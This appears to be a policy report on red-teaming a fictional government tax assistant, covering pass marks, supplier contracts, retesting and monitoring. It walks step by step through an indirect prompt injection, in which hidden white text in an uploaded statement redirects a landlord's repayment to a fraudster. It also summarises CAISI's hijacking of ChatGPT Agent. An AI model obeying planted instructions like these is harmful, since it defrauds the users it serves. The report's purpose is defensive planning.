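| Disclosure of another taxpayer's records | High | High | High |
| A false repayment claim | High | High | High |

Werfel lets the agency raise a score when a failure would reach very many people, be impossible to undo, create legal liability, or become harder to notice over time. The false deadline meets at least the first two conditions, because the planted text could mislead everyone who asks the same question, and a taxpayer who misses the real deadline can't go back and meet it.

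### The tax assistant at three access levels

As before, the fictional assistant receives a million questions a month, about 19,160 of which are jailbreak attempts. The requirement below gets stricter as the assistant gains more access, and each level adds tests to those of the level before it. All the numbers are illustrative, and no law or standard sets them.

| Access level | Harm | Testers | Effort | Pass mark | Release stops if |
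|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published guidance | Forbidden output, such as an insult or personal tax advice | Colleagues, tax officers and five security specialists | 1,000 attempts and 40 expert hours | At most 5 successes in the attempts; none in any specialist's first hour | The assistant misses either mark |
| Published guidance | Wrong answers caused by instructions planted in a page | Security specialists, using a private copy of the search index | 300 trials | No successes | One planted instruction works |
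| Published guidance | Refusal of genuine questions | Tax officers | 1,000 genuine questions | At most 20 refusals | The assistant refuses 21 |
| Personal records | Disclosure of another person's records | Outside red team and fraud investigators | 3,000 attempts and 200 expert hours | No successes | One disclosure occurs, or the logs don't show which records the assistant opened |
| Power to act | A claim or change that the taxpayer did not approve | Outside red team, payment specialists and penetration testers | 10,000 attempts and 400 expert hours | No successes | One unapproved action goes through, or the off switch fails |

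The reasons for the numbers are as follows.

- **5 successes in 1,000 attempts.** The true rate could then be as high as about 1.05%, or some 200 forbidden answers a month, which the agency accepts because each appears only to the person who forced it.
- **40 expert hours, with a clean first hour.** Five specialists working a day each will try more varied methods than one specialist working all week, and the agency assumes that most pranksters give up within an hour.
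- **300 planted pages.** A clean result limits the success rate to about 1%, a looser limit than for records because the attacker must first get text onto an official page.
- **20 refusals in 1,000 questions.** At 2%, the assistant would wrongly refuse about 19,600 genuine questions a month, roughly as many as the attacks it faces.
- **3,000 attempts on records.** A clean result limits the rate to about 0.1%, or about two disclosures a year if one attack in a hundred aims at records.
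- **200 expert hours on records.** A clean result suggests an average of at least 67 hours per success, and at the £490 lost per person in the HMRC fraud, a criminal who needed that long for each victim would earn about £7 an hour.
- **10,000 attempts on actions.** On the same assumption about attackers' aims, a clean result means less than one unapproved action a year.
- **400 expert hours on actions.** The figure is double the one for records because an assistant that can file a claim saves the fraudster the remaining work.

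The calculation based on the criminal's wages leaves out repeated attacks. An attack that takes 67 hours to invent may take minutes to repeat, and the HMRC criminals took about £49 million in all. One successful attack therefore stops release at the two higher levels, however long it took. The limits on yearly harm hold only if real attacks resemble the test attacks.

To pass the tests on records, the assistant will probably need ordinary code that restricts it to the records of the person who has signed in, regardless of the model's output. Werfel recommends requiring human approval for any irreversible or financial action, giving the assistant only the access its job requires, and including an off switch. The tax assistant could show each claim on a separate screen for the taxpayer to confirm. Testers would then attack that screen as well as the conversation.

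Most testers at the lowest level see only what the public sees, but the security specialists also get the system prompt. At the higher levels, the outside team also gets the guardrail design. It tests with accounts for invented taxpayers so that a successful attack doesn't expose anyone's real records.

The head of the online service could accept the residual risk at the lowest level, a deputy head of the agency at the second and the head of the agency at the third. The more serious the possible harm, the more authority the official should have to refuse a launch. None of them should be the manager responsible for meeting the launch date.

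Scaling Ofcom's estimate of 143 person-days for 10,000 prompts to the size of each test, and adding the expert hours, gives roughly 24 person-days for an assistant limited to published guidance, 92 for one that can open records and 285 for one that can also act. The smallest figure is probably too low, because planning a test of 1,000 attempts takes much more than a tenth of the time it takes to plan one of 10,000.

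### What the contract with the supplier must allow

Most agencies will rent their language model from a company. The company's monitoring staff may mistake the red team for real attackers and close the team's accounts, as one company did to a GAO investigator. The agency therefore needs every company involved to give written permission for the attacks.

Legal 500's *GSA’s New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) explains that one company may develop the model, another may host it and a third may build it into the finished product. Under the new American terms, the company that signs the contract can be responsible for a model it does not control. That company may have to rely on the model's developer to tell it about changes and security incidents.

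Those terms come from the General Services Administration (GSA), which runs America.gov and buys technology for other agencies. GSA issued them on 28 September 2026, effective 19 October. They cover contracts in which a language model is a "material feature" and government data goes into or comes out of the model. A tax assistant bought through GSA would be covered.

A published government clause or tender that expressly requires red teaming is hard to find, and GSA's clause is the nearest substitute. It reserves the government's right to run "automated assessments" of a model for safety, among other things, and to suspend its use at any time, according to Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. A program that sends thousands of hostile prompts would probably count as an automated assessment, but it is less clear that a person improvising attacks for a week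 would. Mondaq's *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (2026) points out that the clause overrides suppliers' own commercial agreements. This could help if a supplier's standard terms forbid attempts to bypass its safeguards.

The table compares Werfel's model terms with GSA's final clause. The last column is a suggestion for the tax assistant.

| Subject | Werfel's terms | GSA's clause | Suggested term |
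|---|---|---|---|
| Permission to attack | Audits with 30 days' notice; no right to attack | Automated assessments | Attacks by people and software, before and after release |
| Model changes | 60 days' notice before a material change | Notice within seven days if a change weakens safeguards or performance | Notice before every change, with time to test the new version |
| Logs | Direct access to a record of every output | An audit trail with a summary of the steps the system recorded | Questions, drafts and guardrail results, linked by time |
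| Incidents | Notice within 24 hours | Notice within 72 hours, then daily updates | Notice within 24 hours |
| Repairs | No deadline | No deadline reported | 24 hours for access to records, five working days for forbidden output |

A supplier could meet GSA's seven-day limit by giving notice after the change. In those seven days, the tax assistant would answer about 233,000 questions, about 4,500 of them jailbreak attempts against weaker safeguards. GSA's first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), was more useful to testers because it required suppliers to make reasonable efforts to offer a new model alongside the old one for 30 days, or 15 days for a minor version. GSA has since replaced that draft twice, so an agency that wants the overlap should write it into its own contract.

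The contract also needs a separate term for logs. The first draft of the clause counted logs as government data, which the government owns, but Mondaq reports that the final clause excludes logs and metadata from the outputs that count as government data. MeriTalk's *GSA’s New AI Contract Safeguards Take Effect* describes a right to a summary of recorded steps, but that summary may not show why a guardrail failed to stop a particular attack.

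The suggested repair times are illustrations too. The supplier has only one day to close a working route into tax records because other criminals can copy it within minutes. An insult to a minister does less damage, so the supplier has five working days, which gives it time to check that the repair hasn't broken something else. The agency can use its right to suspend the service while it waits for a repair.

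All these terms are easier to get before the agency chooses a supplier. In August 2025 the British government published a notice, Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *GOV.UK Agentic AI Companion* (2025), seeking companies to develop and pilot an "agentic" companion for the GOV.UK app to guide people through major life events. A companion of this kind may later gain the power to act for people, and a contract that permits test attacks only on a question-and-answer service would then be out of date.

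### In-house testers and independent ones

An agency's own testers know its rules and subject matter. They can test every week, whereas an outside team may test only once, on a single version. Using them also lets the agency keep its system prompt private. Outside testers can be biased too, since a company that wants its contract renewed has a reason to go easy on the assistant.

Outside testers are useful because they don't work for the person who wants to launch. A junior official who discovers a serious fault the week before a minister's announcement may find it hard to insist on a delay. CAISI's experiment with new attacks is better evidence for the value of testers' skill than of their independence, because CAISI did not compare outsiders with equally skilled insiders.

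The disagreement matters less at the lowest access level, where a missed jailbreak usually causes the agency some embarrassment. Once an assistant can open personal records, an outside team is worth the money, because an in-house tester's reluctance to report a fault could compromise taxpayers' privacy. Werfel similarly divides the work, requiring independent accuracy testing before launch and later having the department's own tax law specialists review samples of the answers.

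### Fixed pass marks and expert judgement

A fixed pass mark stops officials from adjusting the standard to fit the results and shows the supplier what it has to achieve. Werfel calls his launch conditions "not negotiable", and his ratings show why judgement alone is a weak basis for a release. For a chatbot that advises on tax credits, he expects in The Tax Adviser that a sudden loss of public trust will score lower than false answers, because the damage to trust builds up gradually. In the appendix, he scores the same risk as high and lets it block the launch of a chatbot with a simpler job. Both views are reasonable, but an agency could launch under one and not the other.

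However, the value of a pass mark depends on the attacks used in the test. A team under pressure can choose easy attacks and report a perfect score. An experienced tester may also notice a near miss that the score leaves out, such as an assistant that refuses to show another person's tax balance but confirms that the person has an account.

A fixed number can also suit one service and not another. Werfel wants people to read at least 20% of his chatbot's answers each week, or 1,600 to 2,000 answers. For the fictional tax assistant, the same rule would mean reading nearly 47,000 a week. The precision of a random sample depends mainly on its size, not its share of the total, so most of that reading would add little precision.

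The agency can use both methods by letting experts block an assistant that has met every mark, but not release one that has missed a mark. This would cause some unnecessary delays, but it would also remove the temptation to explain away a bad result the day before a launch.

### Publishing the results

The public has a good claim to the results, since people can't sensibly decide whether to trust an assistant with their tax affairs if the agency tells them only that it is "resilient". Publishing the results could also help other agencies that use the same model avoid repeating the first agency's mistakes. An agency that expects to publish its pass marks will find it harder to set them embarrassingly low.

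But a detailed breakdown would show attackers where to start. If it showed that the tax assistant resisted every role-play attack but failed against 3% of attacks in another language, an attacker would know to try another language. The Tax Adviser describes the same conflict in fraud detection, where openness makes an AI system easier to explain but also easier to evade.

Secrecy also stops a supplier from training its model on the test questions. GSA's revised draft clause of June 2026 would let the government withhold its tests from a supplier unless the government cited bias as its reason for acting against that supplier, according to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (2026).

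The agency can keep the attack prompts and any unrepaired faults private and still tell the public most of what it is entitled to know. The public mainly needs to know who tested the assistant, how hard they tried, what requirement the agency set and whether the released version met it. A statement that an outside team made 3,000 attempts over 200 hours without reaching another person's records would help a taxpayer much more than a fraudster. The agency could share the attacks privately with other public bodies that use the same model.

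### Delay and the helpline

People can't use the assistant while the agency tests it. If the tax assistant performed like GOV.UK Chat and all its questions were within its scope, a four-week delay would deprive the public of about 740,000 accurate answers. Some of those people would find the answer on a website. Others would phone HMRC, which left about one in seven calls unanswered in 2025–26. A person who gives up may miss a deadline or go without a tax refund. No newspaper will report it, so officials may give too much weight to the risk of a visible scandal and too little to these losses.

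The same delay would also spare the public about 82,000 inaccurate answers. An hour's wait to speak to HMRC does less lasting harm than a leak of tax records to a criminal, because the caller can still get the right answer but the taxpayer can't get the records back. Whether to delay therefore depends on the assistant's level of access. If it only repeats published guidance, a long delay to remove the last few jailbreaks would probably do more harm than the jailbreaks. If it can file claims, a few more weeks of relying on the telephone would do less harm than releasing it with those jailbreaks.

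The delay need not be very long in either case. The tests for published guidance take 24 person-days, which six people could finish in about a week. The tests for an assistant that acts take 285 person-days, which twelve people could finish in about five weeks. Both estimates assume that the work divides evenly and that no repairs are needed.

The agency can also avoid part of the choice by releasing the assistant in stages. In The Tax Adviser, Werfel argues that limited releases bring large benefits while giving an authority time to study the risks. The public could use a version that draws only on published guidance while testers attack the version that can open records. The public version must then be disconnected from the records, rather than merely instructed not to open them.

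## What must be tested again when the assistant changes or begins to act?

A test result applies only to the version that the testers attacked. GOV.UK Chat has already moved from an OpenAI model to Claude, and its search index takes in every edit to the guidance automatically. The assistant that people use in June may differ from the one that passed testing in January. The biggest change comes when an assistant that only answered questions starts to read people's records or act on them.

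### Why a pass expires

The supplier may replace the model. A newer model often resists known attacks better, but it may respond differently to the system prompt and guardrails, which the agency developed using the old model. Moving to another company's model is riskier. NIST reports that models from the Chinese company DeepSeek remain more vulnerable to agent hijacking than leading American models, and that testers could more easily trick them into sending phishing emails and handing over users' passwords.

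The operator also makes changes. For example, staff might notice that the tax assistant often refuses vague questions and add a line to the system prompt telling it to be more helpful. The assistant may then answer more of these questions, but it may also start giving the personal tax advice that its rules forbid.

Guidance changes more often than anything else, and each edit can leave both the assistant and the test out of date. If the government raised the £1,000 allowance for rental income, an assistant that gave the new figure would fail an accuracy test until a tax officer updated the test's ideal answer.

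A passing result can become outdated even if the assistant hasn't changed, because attackers invent new methods, as the testers did in CAISI's hijacking experiment. NIST argues that security tests have to keep evolving for this reason.

### Which tests to repeat

Repeating every test after every change would take too much staff time. By the earlier estimate, a full test of a tax assistant that can act takes 285 person-days, so testing four new models a year would take 1,140. A repeat should take less work than a first test because the team can reuse much of its planning, which makes up 30% of Ofcom's estimate. Even so, most agencies will have to base the scope of each retest on what changed.

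| Change | Tests to repeat |
|---|---|
| The supplier replaces the model | Every test for the assistant's access level, including accuracy and wrongful refusals |
| The operator edits the system prompt | All the hostile prompts, some new ones, and the genuine questions |
| The operator changes a guardrail | Attacks it used to stop, attacks that got past it, and genuine questions |
| Officials edit a page of guidance | Accuracy questions on that subject |
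| The operator adds a new source of pages or changes the search | Planted instructions and accuracy questions |
| Somebody publishes a new attack | That attack, and variations on it, against the current version |
| The assistant gains access to records or the power to act | The full requirement for the new access level |

A supplier can change a model it hosts without telling the agency, even if the contract requires notice. One way to detect such a change is to run a small, fixed set of attacks every night and watch for a jump in the results.

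Suppose the agency runs 200 attacks a night and 0.5% normally succeed, so it expects one success a night. It could set an alarm for four or more successes. Chance alone would set it off about seven nights a year. If a change raised the success rate to 5%, the alarm would go off on the first night about 99% of the time. But if the rate only doubled, to 1%, the alarm would go off about one night in seven. The nightly run therefore catches large changes quickly and small ones slowly, and it can't detect a weakness to attacks outside the set.

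The agency should also decide in advance what happens after a failed retest. The fictional tax assistant passes if at most 5 of 1,000 attacks succeed. If the true success rate of attacks were 1%, the assistant would pass about 7% of the time. But a team that ran the test five times and kept the best result would get a pass about 29% of the time without repairing anything.

### A tax document with hidden instructions

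Suppose the tax assistant can now read a taxpayer's account and change the bank details for repayments. A landlord signs in and uploads a statement of repairs that her letting agent emailed to her. She doesn't know that a fraudster has taken over the agent's email account and added a sentence to the statement in white type on the white page. The attack then takes six steps:

1. Ordinary software extracts all the text from the file, including the white sentence.
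2. The model receives this text together with the system prompt and the landlord's question, which is whether she can deduct the repairs from her rental income. It also receives a list of tools, which are functions it can ask other software to carry out. One tool reads her account and another changes her bank details.
3. The hidden sentence tells AI systems to replace the repayment account with the fraudster's, and the model mistakes it for an instruction from its operator.
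4. The model writes a request to the tool that changes bank details.
5. The software around the model confirms that the landlord has signed in, and makes the change.
6. The landlord gets a correct answer about her repairs. Her next repayment goes to the fraudster.

Guardrails like those on GOV.UK Chat would probably miss this, because the landlord's question is innocent and the answer is accurate. The damage happens at the fifth step, when a request she never sees passes between the model and the tax system.

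The fraudster also needs much less personal data than the criminals in the HMRC case, who had to collect enough to pass as each taxpayer. Here the landlord proves her own identity, and the fraudster uses the hidden sentence to exploit the authority this gives the assistant.

### Where the agency can stop the attack

The simplest protection is not to give the assistant the tool. It could instead link to the tax authority's existing page for changing bank details, which would take the landlord a few extra clicks. If the agency decides that the convenience is worth the risk, it can place several controls between the model's request and the repayment. All of them can run in ordinary code, so instructions in a document can't override them.

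The first control limits the assistant to the user's own record. The software takes the taxpayer's identity from the sign-in and ignores any name or number the model supplies, so a hidden instruction to fetch a neighbour's tax balance would return nothing. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its job requires. Organisations have begun to apply the principle to AI agents, according to a notice in the Federal Register (2026), the US government's official journal. The limit is less convenient for accountants and carers, who need separate permission to act for someone else, and it does not protect the landlord's own bank details.

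The agency could protect those by disabling the tool whenever the model is reading an uploaded file. The landlord would have to start a new conversation to change her details, and the software would have to keep the file's text out of that conversation.

Fresh authentication means making the user prove her identity again just before a sensitive change, for example with a fingerprint or a code. It stops a stranger who picks up an unlocked phone. It may also stop the hidden sentence from taking effect, because the landlord would wonder why a question about repairs requires a second sign-in. But she might sign in again out of habit, and criminals who have stolen enough personal data may pass the second check as easily as the first.

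An identity check is more burdensome when the user doesn't already have a working account. *Opportunities Exist to Improve the Quality of Chat Applications* (2026), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), examined the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), which let staff ask people to verify their identity partway through an online chat. Managers were concerned that staff might have to wait 15 to 20 minutes while a taxpayer created an account. An agency can spare most users this trouble by asking for stronger proof only when a request is risky. Nextgov's *White House mandates agencies use Login.gov for public-facing websites* (2026) reports that US officials have a year to explore raising the level of identity checks according to the risk of each transaction on Login.gov, the government's shared sign-in service.

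Confirmation outside the chat is more informative than a second sign-in because it shows the user what is about to happen. Ordinary software sends the old and new account numbers to the landlord's registered phone and asks her to approve the change. If the assistant asked for approval itself, the hidden sentence could influence the wording, and she might think she was saving her question about repairs. The message takes a few seconds to read, but anyone who has lost the registered phone can't approve the change, and the check fails if she approves without reading.

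The agency can also set fixed rules on payments. The software could block payments to any account that isn't in the taxpayer's name, or reject a second change of bank details within a month. The name rule would stop a fraudster who used an account in his own name, but not one who had opened an account in the taxpayer's name. It would also block some honest people, such as a woman who has changed her name or a man who relies on his sister's account, so the agency would need staff to handle exceptions.

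A delay can still protect the landlord when every other safeguard has failed. The agency might wait seven days before using the new bank details, and immediately send a warning to the landlord's existing phone number and postal address. The warning has to reach her outside the online account, because many victims of the HMRC fraud had no active account where they could see one. The agency also has to hold any repayment that falls due during the delay, or send it to the old bank account.

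This protection can make many legitimate users wait. Suppose 10,000 taxpayers change their bank details in a month and ten of the changes are fraudulent. A seven-day delay would make the other 9,990 people wait almost 70,000 days in total. If it stopped all ten frauds, at the £490 per person lost in the HMRC case, it would save £4,900, or about 7p for each day of waiting. Most of those people would not mind, because they have no repayment due that week, but someone who needs a refund to pay the rent would. The agency could impose the delay only on larger repayments or on accounts that show other signs of fraud. The calculation would be very different if one fraudster sent the same altered document to thousands of landlords.

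Testers can check these controls without fooling the model. They send requests straight to the tools, as if a hidden instruction had already misled the model, and see which ones the surrounding software allows. Ordinary code should treat the same request the same way each time, so a few dozen well-chosen requests can provide better evidence than thousands of prompts. Testers then upload altered documents to test the whole chain, because controls that work separately can still fail together.

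### Two small faults in ChatGPT Agent

In July 2025, CAISI and OpenAI looked for security faults in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that could browse websites and carry out tasks for its user. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI* (2025), the team found two new vulnerabilities, both traditional software flaws and not faults in the language model. Other protections in the product seemed to make both useless to an attacker.

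CAISI then combined the two faults with agent hijacking, and the combined attack succeeded about half the time. Under certain circumstances, it would have let a skilled attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and pose as the user on other websites where the user had signed in. OpenAI fixed the faults within one business day of CAISI's report.

The result is a good reason to put the landlord's confirmation on a separate phone, because an attacker who could pose as her on a website could also press an "approve" button there.

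CAISI's test of ChatGPT Agent also shows why penetration testers and red teamers should work together at the higher access levels. If they had worked separately, the penetration testers might have reported two seemingly harmless faults, and the red team might have found that it could hijack the agent but do little with it. CAISI's team had experts in both fields and used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the faults.

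The account comes from OpenAI, which presents the work as a success and doesn't give the number of trials behind the 50% figure or discuss whether anyone else had found the same faults. CAISI had early access to the product but attacked the released version, which at least some members of the public could already use.

The same article describes a cycle of retesting that an agency could copy on a smaller scale. From May to August 2025, AISI attacked the safeguards that stop OpenAI's products from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI then strengthened them and AISI attacked again. The two met roughly once a week, and AISI produced more than a dozen detailed reports. Some of the faults were in how OpenAI had configured its products, so a test of the model alone would have missed them. These faults let harmful material pass in or out without triggering the checks.

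### Assistants that may soon read records or act

America.gov has the most definite plans. According to FedScoop, Mary Bati of the National Design Studio told an interviewer that Login.gov sign-in is central to the site's second phase, when users will be able to reach services such as Medicare and Social Security. She expects most Americans to be able to apply for a passport online by the end of 2027. The dates for other services are less certain. MeriTalk reports that the White House promised Medicare enrolment "later this year" in its September 2026 fact sheet, while Engadget expected it in 2027.

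Login.gov will become a more attractive target as agencies connect to it. OMB's *Scaling Use of Login.gov to Deliver a Universal Sign-on for Public Services* (2026) makes it the standard way to sign in to federal services, partly to protect them against fraud. The service already has more than 180 million accounts and 500 million sign-ins a year, according to the *Login.gov roadmap* (2026). The government can defend one sign-in service better than hundreds of separate ones, but a criminal who steals a login will be able to use it in more places.

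A login also proves only who a person is, not what an AI agent may do for them. Amy Gleason of the U.S. DOGE Service made this point in November, MeriTalk reports. A person may want an agent to do only a few tasks, but an agent with the person's login can do anything the person can. Gleason asked how people would limit or withdraw an agent's authority and keep track of the agents they had authorised.

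After months of trying to recover wrongly withheld taxes from the District of Columbia, she gave the job to such an agent. It found that the city was waiting for a utility bill, asked her for it, uploaded it and followed up by telephone. Agencies can't red-team every commercial agent that a taxpayer might use, and an agency's guardrails have no effect if the agent goes straight to the website. The limits on payments therefore need to be in the payment system, where they apply to every request.

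In Britain, *GOV.UK app* (Cummings, 2026) announced a test in July that would let people view their driver and vehicle records in the app, and a wider release later in the year. GDS is also exploring how AI agents could help people complete tasks. Displaying a driving record in the app doesn't mean that GOV.UK Chat can read it, but testers should still check this separation, for example by creating a record with an unusual detail for a fictional driver and trying to get the assistant to reveal that detail.

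India's Kar Saathi may already do more than answer questions, since it is unclear whether it can open a taxpayer's file. Business Standard reports that it helps taxpayers track refunds and respond to tax notices, and that officials plan to add more features in phases.

The head of the IRS wants an "AI-first IRS" (Heckman, 2026, *Tax chief pushes 'AI-first IRS' to get more out of agency's workforce*). It is unclear from the slogan whether taxpayers will get an assistant that can act on their accounts, but the IRS already has an automated system that can. Since June 2022, taxpayers who verify their identity by telephone have been able to set up payment plans and make payments through a voice bot, according to TIGTA.

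GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) counts 126 active AI uses at the IRS in June 2025, up from 10 in 2022. Only 49 were in operation, 17 of them for taxpayer services, according to The Washington Times (2026).

### Watching the assistant after release

An agency needs to monitor its assistant in service to decide when to retest it. If the assistant only answers questions, staff can read a random sample of conversations and look for accounts with many blocked attempts. If it can also act, the logs should record every tool request and the documents the model had read before making it. Without that record, investigators would see that the landlord's bank details had changed but might never connect the change to her letting agent's statement.

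Privacy promises can conflict with the need to investigate attacks and false answers. According to MeriTalk, President Trump said at the launch of America.gov that conversations would disappear when users leave. Deleting conversations protects people who ask about an illness or a debt, but it also prevents the operator from reviewing them to find out how an attack worked or who received a false answer. The site could still count blocked questions without keeping their text. Engadget points out that America.gov has not explained how it will reconcile its privacy promises with services that depend on personal data.

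Performance data is useful only if it is accurate. TIGTA found that the data on chat services in the IRS department that collects overdue tax was unreliable. One report showed an employee handling 603 chats at once, although the system allows only three. The reports for 2023 and 2024 also listed 635,684 outcomes for only 613,056 chats. They showed more than half of the chats as unresolved, but the auditors couldn't establish the true number.

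Those figures describe live chats with human staff, not with an AI system. The department's chatbot gives preprogrammed replies, and IRS officials told the auditors that it does not use generative AI. The auditors did not test the voice bots. The audit therefore provides no evidence about jailbreaks or prompt injection. It does show that a tax authority can run a chat service for years without reliable measurements, and an assistant based on a language model would be harder to measure.

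The auditors found faults in the chatbot with simple tests. They typed in 53 search terms, and for 44 the chatbot didn't recognise the term or gave an inadequate response, sometimes a piece of computer code. They also followed 206 paths through its menus and found that 29 of the responses needed improvement, some because of broken links. At the end of a session, the chatbot asked whether its information had been helpful and thanked users for feedback that the IRS was "collecting" to improve the service. Officials admitted that they neither collected nor reviewed the answers.

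The IRS agreed with all nine of the audit's recommendations and says it has fixed the broken links and inadequate responses. TIGTA (2026) lists the recommendation covering these problems as open. That recommendation also calls for a search box in the Spanish version, which the IRS has so far only requested from its supplier.

Human staff can leak records too. TIGTA reviewed 40 employees and found 24 who had worked on several chats at once. Twelve of the 24 had a chat open with a taxpayer who had verified their identity, which raised the risk of sending one person's tax details to another. An agency that compares an assistant with its existing service should therefore measure errors in both.

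### Reports from outsiders

Members of the public will find some faults before the agency does. If they have no official way to report a jailbreak, they may post it online. An agency can set up a disclosure programme, which gives outsiders an address for reports and a promise that staff will deal with them. A bounty programme also pays for useful reports.

In 2025, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AISI published *From bugs to bypasses*, joint advice on programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around an AI model's safeguards. It concerns the most advanced models, but most of it applies equally well to a government assistant. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats* reports that developers should define clearly what counts as a success and deal with known weaknesses before they invite outsiders. They should also make each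 report easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving it a unique number.

For the tax assistant, a clear scope might cover access to records, unapproved changes and planted instructions, but exclude off-topic answers such as football predictions. It should also state which tests outsiders may carry out, because someone who fears prosecution may not report a fault. Anyone testing access to records should have to use accounts for invented taxpayers.

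The NCSC and AISI warn that sorting and managing the reports can take a lot of work. If one in a hundred of the tax assistant's 19,160 monthly jailbreak attempts led to a report, and each report took half an hour to check, staff would spend about 96 hours a month on them. An agency without enough staff could miss a serious report among the trivial ones. Rowe, in *Disclosure advice for AI system developers*, reports advice that developers need mature security management first, or they may not handle the reports properly. The NCSC and AISI also caution that having a programme doesn't automatically make a model safer.

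### Switching the service off

Some faults are too serious to leave the assistant running during a repair, so the agency needs someone on duty at all times with the authority to switch it off without waiting for the official who approved its release. New York City's chatbot stayed online for almost two years after reporters showed that it was giving illegal advice, which suggests that an agency should settle in advance who will decide to shut an assistant down and on what evidence.

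Switching everything off leaves people without the assistant's help, which is especially harmful just before a filing deadline. With separate switches, if the agency discovered the landlord's case, it could turn off file uploads and the bank-details tool while the assistant kept answering questions from published guidance. Testers should try each switch before release and again after any change to the tools, since a new tool may not be connected to the old switch.

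A switch stops only new requests. Changes the assistant has already made to bank details remain until staff find and reverse them, so the logs need to show which changes came through the assistant. With a seven-day delay, staff could cancel every suspicious change from the previous week before it took effect. Without the delay, some repayments might already have been sent.
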